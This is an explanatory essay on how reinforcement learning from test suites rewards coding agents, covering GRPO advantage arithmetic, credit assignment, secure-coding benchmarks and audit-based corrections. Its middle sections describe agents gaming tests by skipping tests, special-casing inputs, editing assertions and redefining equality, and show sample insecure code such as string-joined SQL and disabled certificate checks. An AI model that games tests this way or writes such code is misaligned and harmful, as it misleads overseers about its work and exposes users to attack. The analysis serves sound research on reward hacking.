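# Where penalties land when coding agents trained on tests write subtly unsafe code

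## How passing tests becomes a reward, and how unsafe code can pass

A coding agent is a language model that completes a programming task in many steps, reading files, running commands, editing code, and using the results to choose its next step. Claude Code and Codex CLI are commercial examples. Developers train the models behind these agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For programming tasks, the score usually comes from a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and check whether it does what it should. Tests are inexpensive to run, automatic, and give a definite result.

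Code that passes its tests may still be incorrect, and is even less certain to be safe. It can pass every test and still leave an opening for an attacker. It can also pass because the agent disabled the check that would have failed or copied the expected answers into the program. During training, this unsafe code earns a reward. What the model learns from it depends on which parts of the attempt receive rewards and penalties.

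### One task, from bug report to weight update

Most training tasks come from the history of public software projects. A user files an issue (a written report of a bug or a missing feature), a programmer fixes it, and the project accepts the fix together with some new tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describe how they turn such a change into a task for Alibaba's Qwen models. They separate the repair from the tests, return the repository (the project's whole collection of files) to its state before the repair, and attach a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The script must fail on the broken repository and pass on the repaired one. This shows that the tests detect this bug, but not that they detect anything else.

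Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, started with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python projects and kept 7,249 after discarding those that were too large, were badly described or had unreliable tests. Each training episode starts when the model receives the text of an issue. The model writes a command, such as a search for a function name, and receives the output. It then opens a file, replaces a range of lines, runs something, reads the error and edits again. This can go on for dozens of steps until the model ends the episode with a "submit" command. The model only produces text. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that a separate program, called the harness, executes the commands and appends the results to the text that the model reads next.

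Then the tests run on the submitted code. If they all pass, the reward is one; otherwise it is zero. Golubev and colleagues also reduce the reward for attempts that take too many steps. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an openly published training recipe, uses nearly the same rule with a five-minute limit, so an attempt gets zero if any test fails or time runs out.

A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the reasoning, commands, edits and returned output. The model writes its part of the trajectory in tokens, fragments of words or code that it produces one at a time. A short line of code may take a dozen. Golubev and colleagues eventually allowed up to 131,000 tokens per attempt in training, and the whole attempt receives a single number as its reward.

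A reward of one means little on an easy task, where almost any attempt earns it. Golubev and colleagues therefore have the model try each task ten times and compare each attempt's reward with the average of the ten. They take this comparison from a widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The result, called the attempt's advantage, is positive if the attempt scored above the average and negative if it scored below. When all ten score the same, every advantage is zero, and they drop the group because the model can't learn anything from it.

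The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt somewhat more likely in similar circumstances, and a negative one makes them less likely. The program does not apply this adjustment to output from the environment, such as an error log, because the model did not write it.

Every token the model wrote gets the same advantage in the training of Golubev and colleagues and in *CUA-SWE* (2026), which trains agents on software with a visual interface. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes the same choice for the model in Cursor's commercial code editor, where the final reward covers all tokens, even when the agent had to summarise its work several times and continue from the summary. A search that found the faulty function at step three therefore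 gets the same advantage as a careless edit at step forty. Deciding which parts of an attempt should receive the reward or penalty is the problem of credit assignment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) motivate *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* by arguing that one value per trajectory cannot separate a useful search from a later edit that breaks the repair.

Successful attempts can have this problem too. Together AI's team noticed that an agent may find a correct fix by chance in its first ten steps and then alter random files. The tests still pass, so training reinforces the random edits too. The team therefore excluded any attempt that hit a time or length limit from the training update, so that only deliberate submissions could earn a reward.

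Commercial training usually adds other rewards and penalties. Cursor's team adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes penalties on the tokens that make up a malformed tool call, and a stage of single-answer training that includes tasks where the model must write secure code or repair a vulnerability. But in all these accounts, the reward for finishing a task in a real repository is still given for the attempt as a whole.

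### What unsafe code that passes looks like

Suppose an issue asks for a search function with which customers of a shop can find their own orders by label. An agent might write this:

```python
def find_orders(db, customer, label):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer
             + "' AND label = '" + label + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

A test stores an order with the label "lamp", searches for "lamp" and expects one result. It passes. But the function builds its database command by joining strings, so whatever the customer types becomes part of the command. A customer who types `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, and the database returns everybody's orders. This is SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses,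 works through a similar query and recommends keeping the command and the data apart:

```python
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND label = ?",
        (customer, label)).fetchall()
```

The safe version passes the same test and earns the same reward. The string-joining version is an insecure pattern, meaning code that works as requested but leaves a weakness an attacker can use.

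Whether the tests expose such a pattern can depend on which inputs they happen to use. MITRE mentions the surname O'Reilly, whose apostrophe would break a query of this type even without an attacker. If the test had searched for "O'Reilly" instead of "lamp", the unsafe version would have failed.

Real projects contain many such gaps. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 186 features that human programmers had first written with a vulnerability and later repaired. They kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed separate security tests, while the repaired version passed both. The agent receives a request that describes the feature without mentioning security, as an ordinary user's request would. In every task, a reward based only on the functional tests would therefore give the vulnerable version full reward.

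A second behaviour is the disabled check, where the agent removes, skips or weakens a test, a validation step, a warning or a security control. It can be very small:

```python
response = requests.get(url, verify=False)
```

When a program opens an encrypted connection, it normally checks the server's certificate, which ties the server's identity to a cryptographic key. Python's requests library does this by default, and `verify=False` turns it off. *Request without certificate validation*, a page in the documentation of the vulnerability scanner CodeQL, advises programmers never to turn it off. Without the check, a program may connect to an impostor. MITRE's *CWE-295* includes the case of a router that downloaded software updates with the equivalent option of another tool, which let an attacker on the network supply malicious software. An agent can add `verify=False` without intending harm.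 If the test server in a sandbox has a self-signed certificate, the connection fails, and turning off the check removes the error.

Skipping a test also counts as disabling a check:

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="unreliable")
def test_expired_login_is_rejected():
    ...
```

Pytest, the common test runner for Python, does not count a skipped test as a failure.

Special-casing means writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer without solving the general problem. Take a function that decides who may delete records, and a test that an ordinary user named alice may not:

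```python
def is_allowed(user, action):
    if user == "alice" and action == "delete":
        return False
    return True
```

The test passes, but everyone except alice can delete everything. Special-casing can also be much longer than two lines. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a "compiler" that consisted of a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Special-casing is not always obvious in the code, because real programs contain fixed values too. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists the constants that appear both in the agent's changes and in the tests, and has a reviewer judge each match. An exact expected output or an odd checksum is more suspicious than a zero or a standard error message, which is usually harmless.

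With test tampering, the agent leaves the program wrong and changes the tests or the program that grades them:

```diff
- assert is_allowed("alice", "delete") is False
+ assert is_allowed("alice", "delete") is not None
```

An agent can make any answer pass by changing how its code is tested. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes changes to the tests and their expected outputs from changes to the machinery around them, such as configuration files, time limits and the selection of tests to run. *TestJack* adds a subtler variant, in which the agent redefines equality so that wrong values compare as equal.

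*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) sorts exploits into 54 types. It lists modifying tests and targeting particular test cases as separate types, but these two occurred together more often than any other pair in its 517 trajectories. A model wrote those trajectories on request and human reviewers checked them, so the overlap is poor evidence of how often the two coincide in real training.

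### Untested properties and gamed tests

The examples above are all false passes, meaning wrong or unsafe solutions that the reward counts as correct. They arise in two ways, and what could be done about a false pass depends on how it arose.

Nobody has interfered with the tests that the string-joining query passes. They measure what they were meant to measure, which never included safety against injection. Adding a security test closes that particular gap, and the unsafe query will then fail like any other bug.

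Special-casing and tampering defeat even tests that cover the behaviour in question. One test checks that alice may not delete records, but the agent's code passes it without a working permission system. Adding more tests that the agent can see may only give it more answers to copy. It helps to hold some tests back from the agent, or to restore the original test files before scoring. *The Verification Horizon* similarly distinguishes between false passes that arise passively from thin tests and reward hacking, where the agent earns the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

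A disabled check can be either an untested property or a way of gaming the tests. `verify=False` in the product's own code is usually an untested property, since few test suites include an impostor server. Skipping a test that would have failed is gaming if the grader uses the agent's copy of the tests, but many graders don't. *CUA-SWE* starts scoring from a clean copy of the project, carries over only the permitted edits and rejects changes to protected grading files. When a grader silently discards a skip in this way, the skip gains the agent nothing. Training may still reinforce it, because the attempt can pass thanks to a sound repair elsewhere, and the tokens that wrote the skip also receive the positive advantage.

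The reward cannot distinguish these cases because it depends on a single test result for the finished code. Suppose seven of ten attempts at the order search pass, and two of those seven use the joined strings. Training encourages those two exactly as much as the five safe ones. One of the three failed attempts uses the safe query but returns the orders in the wrong sequence, so training discourages the safe query along with the mistake.

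The agent's intent does not affect the update, which is calculated from the tokens and the advantage. Gui notes that training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its purpose just as it would reinforce a real solution. An agent may join strings because much of the code it learned from does so. It may write `verify=False` to get past an error, or after stating in its reasoning that this will fool the grader. If the tests pass, the update is calculated the same way in each case. People who audit agents have settled on a similar position for practical reasons. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in 2025 that an evaluation's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and it does not try to establish whether the model understood this. *TestJack* accepts remarks in an agent's transcript about just making the test pass only as supporting evidence.

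The first question about any unsafe line that an agent writes during training is whether the line incurs a penalty at all, which requires a test or some other detector that reacts to it. The second is whether the attempt as a whole ends with a positive advantage, which makes the line more likely, or a negative one. The third is which tokens or steps the penalty affects. A penalty on a whole trajectory applies to forty steps of competent reading and searching as heavily as to `verify=False`. The Qwen3-Coder-Next penalty for malformed tool calls is narrower, but those calls are easy to target because a simple rule can identify the offending tokens. It is much less clear which tokens to blame for a permission check that the agent never wrote.

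## What the arithmetic of training says about who is blamed

Two formulas determine how much a training update changes the probability of an unsafe line. One calculates each attempt's advantage, and the other applies that advantage to the tokens the model wrote. Neither has a term for what the line does, so the same insecure query can become more or less likely depending on how the other attempts at the task turned out.

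### The two formulas

For each token the model wrote, the training program works out which change in the weights would make that token more likely after the same preceding text. This direction of change is the gradient of the logarithm of the token's probability. The program adds up the directions for the whole attempt and multiplies the sum by the attempt's advantage, A:

```text
update  ∝  A × [ ∇ log π(token 1) + ∇ log π(token 2) + … + ∇ log π(token T) ]
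```

This is the policy gradient, where π is the probability the model gave a token and T is the number of tokens it wrote. A is outside the brackets, so it multiplies every token's term equally.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO as a way to train models on mathematics, gives the exact formula for the advantage of attempt i, where r is an attempt's reward and G the number of attempts in the group:

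```text
A_i  =  ( r_i − mean(r_1 … r_G) ) / std(r_1 … r_G)
```

The standard deviation, std, measures how spread out the group's rewards are. *DeepSeekMath* also divides each attempt's update by its length, which stops long attempts from outweighing short ones. Some recipes subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) do in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*. Skipping that division changes the size of an advantage but never its sign.

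### The same code in three groups

*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for training agents to write secure code, gives a reward scale that suits a worked example. An attempt earns 1 if it passes both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 if it passes only the functional tests, and −0.5 if it fails both. Training uses eight attempts per task. The table applies this scale to three possible groups of attempts at the order search, where "insecure" means the working query that joins strings.

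| Eight attempts at the task | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of insecure attempts | Advantage of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 fail, 2 insecure | −0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 secure, 2 insecure | 0.875 | 0.217 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 8 insecure | 0.5 | 0 | no update | (none) |

The insecure code earns 0.5 in every row. Among failures it lies 0.75 above the mean, and 0.75 divided by 0.433 is 1.73, so training makes it more likely. Among secure solutions it lies 0.375 below the mean, and training makes it less likely by the same amount. (These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. Dividing by seven would give 1.62.)

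When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the distance between them, so only the number of attempts that earned each reward matters. This is why the half point between secure and insecure code has the same effect as the full point between insecure code and failure. If a fraction k of the attempts earned the higher reward, those attempts get √((1−k)/k) and the rest get −√(k/(1−k)). Raising the reward for secure code from 1 to 10 would change nothing in the group with six secure solutions.

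The distances between rewards do matter when all three outcomes occur together. Suppose four attempts fail, two are insecure and two are secure. The mean reward is 0.125, and the advantages are −0.96 for the failures, +0.58 for the insecure code and +1.35 for the secure code. Training favours the secure code but still reinforces both. A failure earns one point less than insecure code, and secure code earns half a point more, so insecure code gets a negative advantage only if secure attempts outnumber failures by more than two to one. On a hard task, where most attempts fail, training reinforces working insecure code even though the reward includes a security test.

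A designer could prevent insecure successes from ever getting a positive advantage by scoring them at −0.5, the same as failures. However, an agent struggling with a hard task would then get no credit for working but insecure code.

If the reward depends on functional tests alone, insecure code that passes them can't get a negative advantage, because it earns the highest reward available, which can't be below the group's average. The six secure and two insecure solutions in the table would all earn 1, so the program would make no update.

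The eight insecure solutions all receive the same reward, so Wang and colleagues would discard the group, as Golubev and colleagues do. Adding a security test to the reward doesn't help here, because the group contains no secure solution to compare them with. If the model always writes working code but chooses the secure version only 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight will contain no secure version. *Rate or Fate?*, a mathematical analysis of GRPO by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), shows that training can't introduce a kind of solution that the model never produces.

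### Twelve tokens in a thousand

Suppose one of the two insecure attempts in the mostly secure group is 1,000 tokens long, and 12 of those tokens join the strings. If the penalty is spread evenly, each token gets −1.73/1,000, or about −0.0017. The 12 tokens together get about −0.021, which is 1.2% of the penalty. The other 98.8% falls on the searches, test runs and correct code. In an attempt of 100,000 tokens, which is within the range Golubev and colleagues allowed, the same 12 tokens would receive only 0.012%.

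Over many groups, the penalty can still become concentrated on the tokens that distinguish bad attempts from good ones. The advantages in a group add up to zero, with six at +0.58 cancelling two at −1.73. If all eight attempts start with the same search command, the pushes on that command also cancel, at least when the attempts are equally long. The tokens that join the strings appear only in the two penalised attempts, so nothing cancels their penalty.

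But the cancellation is exact only for text that follows an identical history, and two attempts can diverge at the first command. Anything else that happened to distinguish the insecure attempts, such as an extra test run or a different order of reading files, gets the same penalty. It's impossible to tell from one group which of these differences mattered. The evenly spread penalty points in a useful direction on average, but any single update is very noisy.

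### Tests that accept wrong solutions

The rewards in the table came from tests that included a working security test. Most test suites have gaps, and Rad and colleagues calculated how much test error GRPO can tolerate. In their simplest model, each solution is either right or wrong, and the tests misjudge each kind at a fixed rate. They define J as the share of right solutions that the tests accept minus the share of wrong solutions accepted. The average advantage of right solutions then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

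If J is above zero, the probability of a wrong solution shrinks towards zero. Errors in the tests only slow this down, so training at J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. If J is below zero, training drives the model towards wrong solutions. The team saw this reversal at about J = 0 when they trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards.

The calculation assumes that which wrong solutions the suite accepts is random. Under that assumption, a suite that accepts every correct solution and 40% of the wrong ones has a J of 0.6 and should still teach a model to write correct solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, contrasts random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

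The joined query is a systematic error. Both it and the safe query always pass the "lamp" test, so J is zero for the choice between them. A single J for the whole suite hides this. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports from controlled training runs that J poorly predicts the effects of systematic errors. However, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured no overall growth in false passes with real test suites that were too lenient.

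When two kinds of solution earn the same reward, the one that was more common at the start has an advantage. Rad and colleagues derive that, among correct solutions, the most probable one eventually crowds out the rest. The derivation depends only on the rewards being equal, so it should also apply to a safe and an unsafe solution that both pass the tests.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows the same effect in a small example. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the general name for training on automatic checks. The model in the example can give a correct response, a false pass or a rejected response. It has one adjustable score for each, and a higher score means a higher probability. Whenever the false pass is already more probable than the correct response, training increases the odds of the false pass against the correct response.

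Suppose the model builds the query unsafely by joining strings in 30% of its attempts, writes the safe query in 20% and fails the tests in the other 50%. Training gives each passing response a push equal to its own probability times the probability of failure, which is 0.15 for the joined strings and 0.10 for the safe query. Both become more common at first, but the unsafe one's lead grows, even though no test scores it higher. Moya and colleagues stress that this follows from how their example represents the model, and that a real neural network need not behave the same way.

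They also give a general condition for when rising rewards conceal falling quality. Let p be the probability that the tests accept a solution and q the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. The probability of a correct solution is then p(1−q). Acceptance might rise from 67% to 90% during training while q rises from 30% to 50%. The average reward goes up, but correct solutions fall from 47% to 45%. In general, correctness falls whenever the loss from a growing q outweighs the gain from a growing p:

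```text
p × (rate of change of q)  >  (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)
```

In their simulations, the outcome depended heavily on the starting point. When two thirds of responses were accepted at first and 10% of those were wrong, reward and correctness improved together. With 30% wrong, correctness rose and then fell. With 50% wrong, it fell throughout. When the team changed only the features of the rejected responses, the decline in the 30% case could start early, late or not at all within the period they plotted.

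### Why the training record can't expose false passes

Moya and colleagues prove that watching the training run, however closely, does not guarantee that an observer will notice such a decline. Their observer sees every task, response and test result, as well as the model's weights, probabilities and gradients, and lacks only information about correctness from a source other than the tests.

Their first result concerns detection. The proof uses two hypothetical shops with the same code, tests and training program. The first shop only needs its search to work, so every solution that passes the tests is correct. The second also needs protection against injection, so some passing solutions are wrong. If both training runs start from the same weights and use the same random choices, they draw the same task, the model writes the same solution, the tests return the same result and the program makes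 the same update. The runs' records therefore match after the first step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step.

An alarm that uses only this record must go off in both shops or neither, so its chance of catching false passes in the second shop equals its chance of a false alarm in the first. A longer run with the same tests doesn't change that.

We can know that some accepted solutions are wrong without knowing which ones. If the correct and wrong ones were swapped, they would all still pass the tests and the record would be the same. A monitor that labels accepted solutions from that record would give the same labels in both cases. Each label would be right in only one case, so the monitor's error rate would be at least 50% in one of them.

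The same swap of labels shows that no automatic correction relying on the record can reliably target false passes. An update that makes false passes rarer under one labelling makes correct solutions rarer when the labels are swapped. The common penalty for moving far from the starting model has the same limitation, because it limits the distance the model moves but doesn't steer it towards correct solutions and away from false passes.

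How much this matters in practice depends on what "guarantee" means. The proofs require a monitor to work for every definition of correctness that fits the tests, including one that counts the joined strings as right and the safe query as wrong. Anyone who knows about SQL injection can dismiss that definition after reading the code. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can rule out such definitions, and that a particular monitor may work well on a particular task. A human reviewer can flag the joined strings by using knowledge of databases that the test results don't contain.

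The analysis also assumes that the tests and the mix of tasks stay fixed, and that the tests never reject a correct solution. Real test suites do reject some correct solutions, but allowing for that only adds more possible definitions of correctness, so it doesn't solve the monitor's problem.

### Adding information through audits

If the missing ingredient is knowledge of correctness, a developer can buy some. Moya and colleagues propose to audit some of the accepted solutions, where an audit reveals whether a solution is really correct. For the order search, it might be a security review. Their method, projected audit correction, then changes the update:

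```text
update  =  g  −  λ × P h
```

Here g is the direction that raises the probability of acceptance fastest, h is the direction that raises the probability of the audited false passes fastest, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting h itself might make correct solutions rarer along with false passes, because the two have much in common. The projection P therefore removes the part of h parallel to g. The remainder does not immediately affect how fast total acceptance grows. Accepted solutions are either correct or false passes, so any probability the correction takes from false passes goes to correct solutions.

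The team proves that the share of false passes falls whenever the correction is stronger than the pressure from the reward. They also bound that share over a whole stretch of training. The contribution from the starting share decays exponentially, and the contribution from continuing pressure shrinks as the correction gets stronger. The proof assumes exact gradients, audits that cover every false pass the model might produce, and a correction that stays strong enough throughout.

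Auditing a random selection of solutions, rather than all of them, still gives the right direction on average if the program gives more weight to solutions that had a small chance of selection. However, large weights make individual corrections erratic, and the guarantee doesn't cover solutions that had no chance of selection.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a false pass. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on 30% correct answers, 30% false passes and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of its answers on test prompts, but only 2.2%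 were correct. With the correction and a full audit, 97.2% were correct, and with only a quarter of the accepted answers audited, 95.2% were.

That is a very large effect from a modest number of audits. But the task was tiny, the model had learned the shortcut before the run began, and the audits were always right, unlike security reviews. The theory doesn't cover audits with systematic mistakes, such as those of a scanner that misses one class of vulnerability.

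The correction also applies to whole responses. It can turn the reward for a false pass into a penalty, but that penalty still falls on every token in the response.

### What finer credit could gain

The main argument for dividing credit more finely is that it reduces noise. *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument formally for a method that trains models to repair programs and distributes reward over edited lines. When a single reward applies to all T tokens of a patch, the variance of the estimated gradient grows in proportion to T. If an allocator places the reward only on the k tokens that matter, the variance grows in proportion to k. In the paper's example, 20 tokens of a 100-token patch are real edits and the rest are headers, surrounding lines and formatting, so a perfect allocator would reduce the variance fivefold.

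The argument requires an allocator that can already identify which tokens matter. It also assumes that no token's gradient is extremely large and that the contributions of different tokens are nearly independent. Near-independence is doubtful for code, where one choice often determines the next twenty tokens.

The comparison is flawed because every token has a weight of one when the reward is undivided, but all the weights together add up to one when it is divided. If the weights add up to one in both cases, concentrating them on 20 tokens gives five times as much variance as spreading them evenly over 100, because the evenly spread weights are so small.

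The idea still holds when measured by signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose only the 20 edit tokens carry information, and each of the other 80 adds as much noise as an edit token does. Ignoring those 80 improves the ratio by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2, so training needs a fifth as many attempts for the same precision. With 12 vulnerable tokens among 1,000, it would need about 1/83 as many.

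Real allocators improve the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio much less than an ideal allocator would. In their experiments, Li and colleagues measured a rise from 1.42 to 1.83, or 29%.

### Dividing a reward that is wrong

All of this assumes that the attempt's advantage has the right sign. Suppose an allocator could identify the 12 tokens that join the strings and place the entire advantage on them. When most of the other attempts are secure, the 12 tokens would receive −1.73 instead of −0.021, a penalty 83 times as strong. When most of the other attempts fail, the same code has an advantage of +1.73, so the allocator would reinforce the vulnerability 83 times as strongly. When all eight attempts are insecure, the advantage is zero and the allocator has no effect.

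An allocator that divides an advantage into non-negative shares can't change the advantage's sign. If a false pass has a positive advantage, the allocator can at most give the vulnerable tokens a share of zero. Even that requires identifying those tokens, which methods that learn from test results aren't trained to do. Li and colleagues train their allocator with every edited line of a passing patch as a good example. The method of Kumar and colleagues finds where a failing program first departs from a reference solution, but it spreads the advantage evenly across a program that passes all its tests. In both methods, the shares add up to the original total.

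When the reward comes from functional tests alone, a false pass gets the full reward, so its advantage is never negative. Dividing that advantage differently can't produce a penalty. A penalty requires new information from a source such as a security test that lowers the attempt's reward, an audit, or a detector that flags the line.

*DeepSeekMath* describes one way to bring in such a source during training. A second model scores every step of an attempt, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. A careless edit can therefore have a negative advantage even in an attempt that passes its tests, if the scoring model detects the carelessness. The edit's bad score also lowers the advantage of every earlier step, including the search that found the right function.

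## Secure-coding benchmarks: how often working code is vulnerable

Security tests can catch some vulnerabilities that functional tests miss, and several research groups have written them for fixed sets of programming tasks. These groups mostly use the tests to compare finished models, although SecureVibe uses similar tests for training. The results give a rough idea of how many unsafe solutions would pass if the reward depended only on functional tests.

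### From an old vulnerability to a new task

Zhao and colleagues built the SusVibes benchmark from 186 features that human programmers had first written with a vulnerability. The team started with about 20,000 records of repaired vulnerabilities in open-source software. About 2,000 concerned Python projects, and about 450 of those used a recent version of Python and came with changes to the tests. The team needed repairs with new tests because those tests detect the vulnerability.

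For each repair, the team started from the previous version of the project, in which the feature worked but was vulnerable. One coding agent deleted the feature's code. A second agent, told to leave out security, read the deleted code and wrote a GitHub-style issue requesting the missing feature. Because it worked from the vulnerable code, it could not reveal the repair. A third agent checked line by line that the request called for everything in the repaired code. If it didn't, the team repeated the process with a larger deletion.

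Human programmers wrote the tests. Those that existed before the repair check whether the feature works, and those added with the repair check whether it is secure. The benchmark draws on 100 projects and covers 79 CWE types. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions change 175 lines on average. A typical task has 67 functional tests but only three or four security tests.

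An agent gets one attempt per task, with up to 200 steps. FuncPass is the share of tasks on which its solution passes the functional tests, and SecPass is the share on which it also passes the security tests. In the original experiments, the research agent SWE-agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest FuncPass, at 57.0%, and a SecPass of 11.8%. It produced 106 working solutions, and 84 of them were vulnerable. None of the 12 combinations of agent and model had a SecPass above 12.9%.

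The prompt in these runs did include a one-line reminder to follow good security practice. Zhao and colleagues also tried two stronger hints with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In the first, the agent picked the likely weaknesses from a list of CWE types before writing any code. SecPass rose to 14.5%, but FuncPass fell 7 points to 50.0%, so the agent gained five secure solutions and lost 13 working ones. It picked about seven weaknesses per task, although most tasks have only one, and the team suspects that concentrating on security made it overlook functional requirements.

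In the second, the prompt named the task's actual weakness. SecPass rose to 15.1%, and FuncPass fell by only 1.6 points. But nearly three quarters of the working solutions still failed the security tests.

### The newest models

Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and newer models do better on both scores. The most recent results come from Endor Labs, which sells a security product for coding agents. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to newer agents and models, with 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. Each agent gets one attempt and is told to follow security best practices.

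*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported 87.2% FuncPass and 37.4% SecPass for Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A few days later, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported 82.1% and 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table also includes the secure share of working solutions, which *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) calculated for five combinations of agent and model.

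| Model | Agent | Secure share of working solutions | FuncPass | SecPass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 42.9% | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 41.5% | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 43.9% | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 29.7% | 67.6% | 20.1% |
| Fable 5.0 | Claude Code | 32.4% | 60.3% | 19.6% |

Haynes reports that the first row represents 156 working solutions, 67 of them secure. With the row's percentages, these counts imply that 179 of the 200 tasks were counted. Endor Labs excludes the others because their security tests require details that an independent programmer would be very unlikely to guess.

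In February 2026 the company had run SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet and measured 55.3% working solutions and 7.8% secure ones, which corresponds to 99 and 14 solutions on the same scale. Fable 5.1 has 57 more working solutions and 53 more secure ones. The secure share of working solutions has therefore tripled, from 14% to 43%, while the number of working but vulnerable solutions has gone from 85 to 89.

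Haynes notes that the two newest models have almost the same secure share, and suggests that this reflects the difficulty of the problem more than a weakness of either model. Two models are weak evidence for that. The secure share also depends on which tasks a model gets working, since a stronger model's share includes harder tasks. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by comparing four models only on tasks that all four had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most secure, at 30.4% compared with 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet, even though it generally had the lowest FuncPass.

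Small differences between scores mean little. When Endor Labs ran 20 of the tasks ten times, the standard deviation was about 4 points for FuncPass and about 3.4 for SecPass. The company recommends reading leaderboard scores with a margin of two to three points, and the gains from the stronger hints in SusVibes barely exceed that margin. The choice of harness can affect scores much more. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5.0 scored 72.6% on FuncPass and 29% on SecPass in the Cursor code editor, well above its results in Claude Code, where it often ran out of time.

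For training, it also matters whether a model ever writes a secure solution. At least one of the first 13 combinations Endor Labs tested produced a working solution for 90.5% of tasks, but a secure one for only 33.0%. On the remaining tasks, every attempt in a group might be insecure, as in the eight order searches, leaving no secure solution to reinforce even if the reward includes a security test. Fable 5.1 alone now solves more tasks securely than those 13 combinations did. Repeated attempts by one model could also produce secure solutions that single attempts miss.

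### Smaller tasks and other graders

Other benchmarks differ from SusVibes mainly in how much code the model writes. CWEval uses short problems in a single file. BaxBench requires a complete web backend, the part of an application that runs on the server. SecureAgentBench, like SusVibes, starts from vulnerability repairs in real projects. All four test whether the code works and whether it is secure. The table gives their sizes, as reported by Zhao and colleagues.

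| Benchmark | Setting | Lines edited per task | CWE types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | one file | 10 | 31 |
| BaxBench | new backend, no existing code | varies | 13 |
| SecureAgentBench | real project | 42.5 | 11 |
| SusVibes | real project | 175 | 79 |

BaxBench and its successor AutoBaxBench grade security by attacking the finished program. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used 96 tasks, made up of 24 AutoBaxBench applications in four programming frameworks each. One scripted attack sends database commands in place of ordinary input and checks whether records leak. Another checks the application's stored data for unencrypted passwords. A successful attack is good evidence of a vulnerability because it works on the running program, however the agent wrote the code.

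Recent models show a large gap between working and secure code on other tasks too. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers also avoided the security flaw the task targeted. The security company Checkmarx paid for the work and said it had no influence on the tests or conclusions.

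The vendor Veracode (2026) reports much higher security scores in its October edition, with an average of 62% for 18 models and a best score of 73%, shared by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. But its tasks are far smaller and its grader is different. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the model completes one function from a comment, and the company's own static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, looks for four kinds of flaw. The score measures how often the analyser finds none of them.

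The average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, recalculated the figures and found that the four flaw categories average only 50.4%, with no explanation for the difference from the reported average. Veracode tested 11 models in July, so part of the six-point rise since then may come from a change in which models were tested.

### Flaws without a faulty line

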